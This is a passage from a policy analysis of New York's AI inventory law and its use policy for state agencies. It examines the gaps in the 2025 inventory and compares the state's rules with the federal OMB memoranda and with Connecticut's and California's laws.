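The Empire Center, a think tank critical of public spending, called the first act "an early Christmas present" for the public employee unions. The Manhattan Institute, which favors wider use of AI in government, argues that successive amendments turned an accountability law into a job-protection law. Its chronology matches the texts of the acts. The legislature twice enacted human-review and impact-assessment duties and twice repealed them before they applied, while extending the job protections to nearly every public employer.

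Its conclusion is less convincing for the years ahead because the job protections expire on July 1, 2028, while the inventory and the state agencies' lists of employment tools do not. Unless the legislature renews the protections, mostly disclosure requirements will remain after that date.

The act's protections cover only systems that directly impact the public, so the institute also goes too far in claiming that the act prevents AI from performing almost any task that civil servants now perform. The institute concedes that a drafting assistant might fall outside the protections. It found no formal disputes under the act, though it notes that such cases often stay private for a year or more. The wider rollout of AI Pro came two months after the latest amendment, so the act has not stopped agencies from adopting AI for everyday office work.

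### The first inventory

ITS published the first inventory on December 30, 2025. By Zou's count, it listed 19 systems from only 13 of the state's roughly 100 agencies. At the February 2026 budget hearing, Rai acknowledged that 19 seemed low.

According to a disclaimer, ITS had not "independently validated" the entries. ITS could have checked at least some of them, because section 103-e entitles it to any information it needs from any state agency. Comparing the entries with the state's contract records would have raised questions about several agencies.

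Some of the listed systems have been involved in legal disputes. The Higher Education Services Corporation, which handles student aid, reported AI-generated narration that is part of a class action alleging voice theft. The Office for People With Developmental Disabilities reported software for detecting distracted driving that was the main subject of a $4.25 million privacy settlement in 2025. The inventory omits these disputes because its columns describe what a system is for, not how well or lawfully it works.

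### Why systems are missing

Zou found several publicly known systems missing from the inventory, including the DMV's facial recognition software. Rai suggested that ITS might have withheld submissions for privacy or safety reasons, but wasn't sure. Rai's uncertainty is surprising because ITS decides what to withhold under section 103-e and should know how many submissions it withheld.

The State Police may be absent from the inventory because their systems were withheld. Contract records show that both the State Police and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services use Dataminr, an AI tool that monitors for threats, but the inventory lists only the division's use. Neither the State Police nor ITS would say whether the police had submitted any systems. A police spokesperson said that the force uses Dataminr "for notifications only, not for criminal investigations", so it may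 instead consider its use too minor to report. That argument would be weak if the notifications affect where officers go, because the statute names both law enforcement and emergency services.

ITS has less apparent reason to withhold a system that an agency has publicized. The Office of Children and Family Services had publicized a subcontractor's use of AI to monitor and train caseworkers, but the office does not appear in the inventory. The office did not comment, but it may have regarded the software as an internal tool, which the inventory excludes. This is defensible if the software only helps new caseworkers practice interviews, but much less so if its assessments change how caseworkers handle real families.

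At least seven county social services departments use chatbots to help handle calls about public benefits such as food assistance. These chatbots clearly deal with the public, but it is unclear who has to report them. Onondaga County, which did not take part in the first round, had told the state's Office of Temporary and Disability Assistance about its chatbot. The other six counties that Zou identified did not respond. If a county and the state office each assume that the other will report a system, it will go unreported.

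Agencies also seem to differ over which systems they should report. One agency reported the narration software, though it makes no obvious decision about anyone, while others left out tools that police and caseworkers use. The auditors had found that agencies lacked the training to identify their AI systems and had predicted that the inventory would miss some.

ITS's spokesperson defended the state's record on transparency but did not say how many agencies submitted systems or which ones had to take part. ITS could clear up much of the uncertainty without revealing anything sensitive by publishing the number of systems it withheld and the names of the agencies that reported having no AI systems.

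### Who must report in the second round

ITS is due to publish the second inventory on December 30, 2026. It will be the first since the June 2026 revision limited the policy's reporting duty to "state agencies". That wording matches section 103-e, which has only ever covered state agencies, so the revision may only be meant to align the policy with the law. But it could also exempt bodies that only the policy had required to report, possibly including public authorities such as the MTA.

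The LOADinG Act defines "state agency" in two ways. The definition for the lists of employment tools expressly includes public authorities, but the general definition, which governs the inventory, does not mention them. The MTA may therefore have to list its hiring software on its own website but not have to report to ITS on AI that affects its passengers.

The revised wording also gives county departments a better argument for not reporting in the second round, because a county is not a state agency under the general definition. The safest course is for the state agency that supervises a county program to agree with the county in writing, before October 31, on which of them will report each system.

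## How the policy compares with federal guidance and other states' rules

The nearest equivalent to New York's policy is the guidance on how federal agencies may use AI, issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for those agencies. There have been two versions. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, came out eleven weeks after New York's policy took effect. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, replaced it in April 2025, under President Trump. Neither version binds state agencies, even those that pay out federally funded benefits.

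| | New York's policy | M-24-10 (replaced) | M-25-21 (current) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Direct impact on the public, including "meaningful" influence | Rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI | High-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for a significant decision |
| Before use | Risk assessment | Impact assessment, real-world test, independent evaluation | Impact assessment with an independent reviewer, and testing |
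| Human oversight | A person gives final approval; no automated final decisions | Extra oversight of decisions with significant effects | Oversight "suitable" for the use |
| Notice and appeal | Chatbots must disclose that they are not human | Notice of adverse decisions, human review, opt-out | Human review and appeal, when appropriate |
| Who checks | The agency; the Comptroller may audit | The agency's chief AI officer, and OMB | The agency's chief AI officer, and OMB |
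| Public reporting | Yearly list of systems with public impact | Yearly list of AI uses, with details of risks | Yearly list of AI uses, plus summaries of waivers |

In IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use procurement standards*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the 2025 rules "a refinement and iteration of what was already in place". That fairly describes how agencies must organize themselves, but it understates what people affected by a decision lost.

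### What triggers the duties

M-24-10 required the same minimum practices for safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI, and added duties on discrimination, notice and appeal for rights-impacting AI. M-25-21 merges the two categories into "high-impact AI". A use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on, for example, civil rights, access to public programs, or health and safety.

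M-24-10 already told agencies to ask whether an AI output was a principal basis for a decision, but it also presumed that any AI serving a listed purpose was covered. Under M-25-21, that presumption applies only if the output is also a principal basis. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) slightly simplifies this change, describing it as a move from AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes to AI that is "the principal basis" for them.

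M-25-21's use of "*a* principal basis" also matters, because it means a decision can have several. OMB's companion memorandum on procurement restates the test as "*the* primary basis", which would let an agency exclude a score from the definition whenever a caseworker also reads the file. An official who needs the definition should use M-25-21's wording.

New York's policy covers AI that "meaningfully influences" an outcome. This test is closer to the older federal wording and easier to meet than the one in M-25-21. For example, a benefits score that counts as one factor among five could fall under New York's policy but not under M-25-21.

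The federal list of uses presumed to be high-impact is far more specific than New York's. Its 15 categories include biometric identification in law enforcement, tracking private vehicles in public places, detecting benefit fraud, and translation that directly informs an agency's decision. An official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact must say so in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons where the law allows. Under such a rule, the DMV would have had to leave a record if it exempted its facial recognition software.

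In the 2025 inventory, federal agencies decided that 110 uses they had presumed to be high-impact were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analyzed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that many agencies had relied on the "principal basis" wording, which she called "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, said it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, and much easier to tell whether it is part of the process at all.

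The narrowing has had a modest effect so far. Brookings could match more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Agencies kept 175 of the earlier rights- or safety-impacting uses in the high-impact category and downgraded 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Agencies relied on the "principal basis" test for more than half of the downgrades. Eight other uses became high-impact for the first time.

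Hiring may be where the two governments diverge most. M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening among the uses it presumes to be high-impact. But in August 2026 the federal personnel office advised that AI that supports evaluating applicants probably falls outside that category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The two federal positions are compatible only if the tool's output carries little weight in the decision. New York's inventory law explicitly names hiring, and a tool only has to influence the result meaningfully to be covered.

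### Testing, deadlines and waivers

M-25-21 sets seven minimum practices for high-impact AI: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, training for operators, human oversight, a way to seek human review or appeal, and a channel for feedback from users and the public.

The federal impact assessment covers more than New York's risk assessment, as published accounts describe it. The agency must state the expected benefit and support it with metrics or analysis, describe the data behind the system, estimate costs, and schedule reassessments. Someone in the agency who had no part in developing the system must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. In June 2026, New York dropped joint assessments with ITS, which had been its nearest equivalent to an outside review.

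An agency must test a system even when the vendor keeps the model secret, either by querying the service and observing the results or by giving the vendor evaluation data and collecting the answers. New York's corrections department, which had no error rate for its phone monitoring, could have used the first method without the vendor's help.

M-25-21 also partly addresses Lin's complaint that New York sets no risk tolerance. An agency must stop a high-impact use of AI if it can't properly mitigate the risks. The memorandum does not define proper mitigation, so the agency still has a lot of discretion, but an auditor can at least ask why it continued the use.

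Agencies originally had until December 1, 2024 to comply with M-24-10 or stop using noncompliant AI, and could ask OMB for up to one more year. M-25-21 gave them a new 365-day period, which ended on April 3, 2026. (Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* gives April 15.) FedScoop found that several agencies revised their inventories around the deadline, and that some removed the high-impact label from certain uses. A closer look at a system can justify removing the label, but doing so is also the easiest way to comply.

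A federal agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must recertify the waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary unless law or policy prevents it. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them, though the agency must still apply the practices where it can. New York also lets agencies request exceptions, but published accounts mention neither a standard for granting them nor a public list of them.

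### Buying AI from vendors

Several of the failings that the 2025 audit found came from contracts, which the federal government addresses in a separate memorandum, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025). The memorandum covers contracts from solicitations issued 180 days or more after April 3, 2025, and older contracts that an agency renews after that point.

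Agencies must decide early, as far as they can, whether a purchase is likely to involve high-impact uses, and must test proposed products where practicable. The contract must permanently bar the vendor from using non-public agency data to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent. It must also let the agency test the system regularly with data the vendor can't see. These terms would have settled whether the vendor of the Office for the Aging's companion device could reuse what older people told the device.

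The memorandum is less strict about dormant features, which left New York's DOT unable to say whether it had an AI system. Agencies need only consider requiring vendors to announce new AI features before adding them. Such a clause would be little burden, though, and a New York agency could add one to its own contracts without waiting for ITS.

In a December 2025 memorandum, OMB also told agencies to buy only large language models that meet its "Unbiased AI Principles", which GovExec (2025) traces to President Trump's orders against "woke" AI. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their policies. Vendors must supply documentation on training, risk mitigation and test scores, and the guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. New York's policy has no similar political purpose,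 but the documentation would help any agency assessing a product it did not build.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has found that agencies and vendors struggle to work out when in a purchase they should assess risks, because all this AI guidance applies in addition to the ordinary procurement rules. New York's policy is eight pages long and quick to read.

### Who checks compliance

Each federal agency must have a chief AI officer, and the largest agencies must also have a governance board under the deputy secretary. The officer tracks high-impact uses and waivers and oversees compliance, but must also promote the adoption of AI. The federal system therefore has the same conflict of interest that weakens self-assessment in New York.

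The federal memorandum gives outsiders more documents to check than New York's policy does. Every two years until 2036, each federal agency must publish either a plan for complying with the memorandum or a statement that it does not use covered AI and does not expect to. New York publishes no such statements, so an agency's absence from the state's inventory is weak evidence that the agency does not use AI.

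The federal rules also depend on independent auditors to check whether agencies follow them. In September 2026 an inspector general reported that the Small Business Administration needed an AI governance board and better classification of its high-impact uses (FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026)). M-25-21 had given large agencies 90 days to set up their boards. New York's Comptroller had found similar governance gaps in 2025.

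### Does size explain the gap between the inventories?

The 2025 federal inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI, while New York's lists 19 systems. Clara Langevin told Zou that the federal criteria are more "robust" because agencies must determine whether each use could harm people's civil rights, privacy, health or safety. She also pointed to a multi-stage review that evaluates systems for higher-impact uses. Senator Gonzalez also considers the federal effort more successful.

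The totals are poor evidence for this because the federal list includes internal tools, which New York leaves out, and covers projects at every stage. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that only 1,818 of the uses were in operation or in a pilot. The federal list also counts uses rather than products, so one product can appear many times. Microsoft's Copilot accounts for 102 entries, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

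By a rough calculation, workforce size can't account for the gap between the federal and New York counts. New York has more than 100,000 state employees. If the number of AI systems rose in proportion to staff, the 3,611 federal uses would imply a federal workforce of at least 19 million. The actual civilian workforce is about two million.

The 445 high-impact federal uses are a better comparison because they affect the public most. There are 23 times as many of them as New York's total. If uses grew in proportion to workforce, that would imply a federal workforce of at least 2.3 million, which is not far from the actual number. Size could therefore explain much of the gap in this category.

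This comparison probably makes New York look better than it should. The federal test is narrower, so New York should have more systems per employee. The two million also includes civilians at the Defense Department, which does not list its uses, and this lowers the federal rate. But the Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the 445, and few state agencies resemble a national hospital system.

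The comparison is less favorable to New York at the level of individual agencies. Brookings found that federal agencies with fewer than 1,000 employees reported an average of five uses each, compared with 48 for midsize agencies and 211 for large ones. The 13 New York agencies that reported any uses averaged 1.5, even though they include the DMV and the Labor Department, which each have more than 1,000 employees. Some of the uses reported by small federal agencies will be internal tools, but New York's average still looks low.

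The strongest support for Langevin comes from NASA, which reported 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. Its spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's actual use of AI had not changed much. NASA had started to list research uses after changes in the reporting requirements and feedback on its earlier submission. If clearer instructions can raise one agency's total that much, New York's total of 19 may reflect its instructions more than its actual use of AI.

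Two published growth rates for reported federal AI uses differ, and neither measures how fast agencies adopted AI. GovExec reports a rise of 105% in a year, from 1,757 uses, while Brookings reports 69%. The rates differ because they start from different totals. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives a 2024 total of about 2,133.

Federal agencies have listed more AI uses, but the entries have not always improved. Langevin is right that federal agencies have to answer better questions, but most have left some of them blank. According to Brookings, more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lack some of the risk information that OMB requires. Friedler told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs had described its safeguards for veterans in more detail in 2024.

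New York could easily copy one federal reporting rule. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lets agencies report common commercial tools together but requires them to list each high-impact use separately. Under a similar rule, ITS could ask for a single line about translation apps and focus on systems such as the Labor Department's hiring platform.

### Connecticut, California and the New York courts

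Connecticut put its inventory into law in 2023, two years before New York did. Public Act 23-16 requires the state's Department of Administrative Services to list every AI system that state agencies use, whether or not it affects the public, which avoids disputes over "back-office" tools. Each entry must show whether the system made, informed or materially supported a decision, and whether the agency assessed its impact before launch. From February 2024, the act also barred agencies from introducing an AI system without such an assessment. New York's inventory has no column for a system's role in decisions or for a prior impact assessment, though agencies should already have this information on file.

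California's 2023 inventory law, Assembly Bill 302, covers only high-risk systems, which it defines as automated systems that "assist or replace" discretionary human decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. That sounds broader than the federal test, because assisting is enough. Yet California reported that none of its agencies used AI in a high-risk way in 2025, despite public controversies over several programs, as Zou notes. Evidently, a broad definition does not produce a full list when agencies classify their own systems and expect trouble for reporting any as high-risk. New York's inventory has 19 entries to California's zero, but it also seems incomplete.

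NYS-P24-001 does not bind New York's own courts, whose interim policy of October 2025 limits generative AI to approved tools and requires training. A court employee therefore has to check a list, while an agency employee may have to judge whether a use meaningfully influences someone's rights. The court rule is easier to follow and audit, but it is also narrower. Approving a product does not determine which tasks it suits, and a rule about generative AI does not cover scoring models.

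### One benefits tool under three sets of rules

Suppose benefits offices in New York, California and the federal government each buy the same tool. It reads an application, predicts whether the applicant is eligible, and gives a score to a caseworker, who makes the decision.

New York's rules cover the tool because access to government benefits is on the statute's list and the score influences the result. Before launch, the office needs its leaders' approval, an Information Owner and a risk assessment. It must report the tool to ITS by October 31. A person must make every final decision, so the office can't let the software reject low scorers by itself.

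The federal office could argue that M-25-21's seven practices for high-impact AI don't apply to its tool, an argument New York's office does not have. The memo presumes that AI for deciding benefit claims is high-impact, but only if the score is a principal basis for the decision. If caseworkers verify each applicant's income and household themselves and treat the score as a prompt, an official could document that the score is not a principal basis, and the office would not have to follow any of the seven practices for this tool. If caseworkers mostly follow the score, the office must follow all seven, including a test before launch and an independent review, which go beyond New York's reported requirements.

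The federal office may, however, be able to automate more. M-25-21 requires suitable human oversight but does not expressly ban automated final decisions. It relies more on human review and appeal afterwards to correct mistakes. Suppose the tool wrongly marks 490 eligible people as ineligible, as in the earlier example, and the office automatically rejects them all. If 40% appeal and every appeal succeeds, 196 people get their benefits and 294 do not. New York's rule could protect all 490, but only if caseworkers check each file properly.

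People also need to know what happened before they can appeal. Under M-24-10, the federal office would have had to notify applicants when AI led to an adverse decision, tell them about any right to appeal, and offer a way to opt out. M-25-21 keeps the appeal requirement but drops the specific requirements for notice and opt-out. Published accounts of New York's policy mention no notice, appeal, or opt-out for a scoring tool, though the benefit program's own rules may give applicants a hearing.

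California's office has to determine whether the decision is discretionary. If caseworkers weigh circumstances, the tool assists a discretionary decision with a legal effect and belongs in the state's high-risk inventory. If eligibility follows from fixed income limits, the office could argue that the decision isn't discretionary, even though a wrong score would harm an applicant just as much. The inventory law requires reporting but does not itself require a caseworker to approve each result. If the office also uses generative AI to communicate directly with applicants about their benefits, a separate 2024 California law requires the message to disclose that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human employee.
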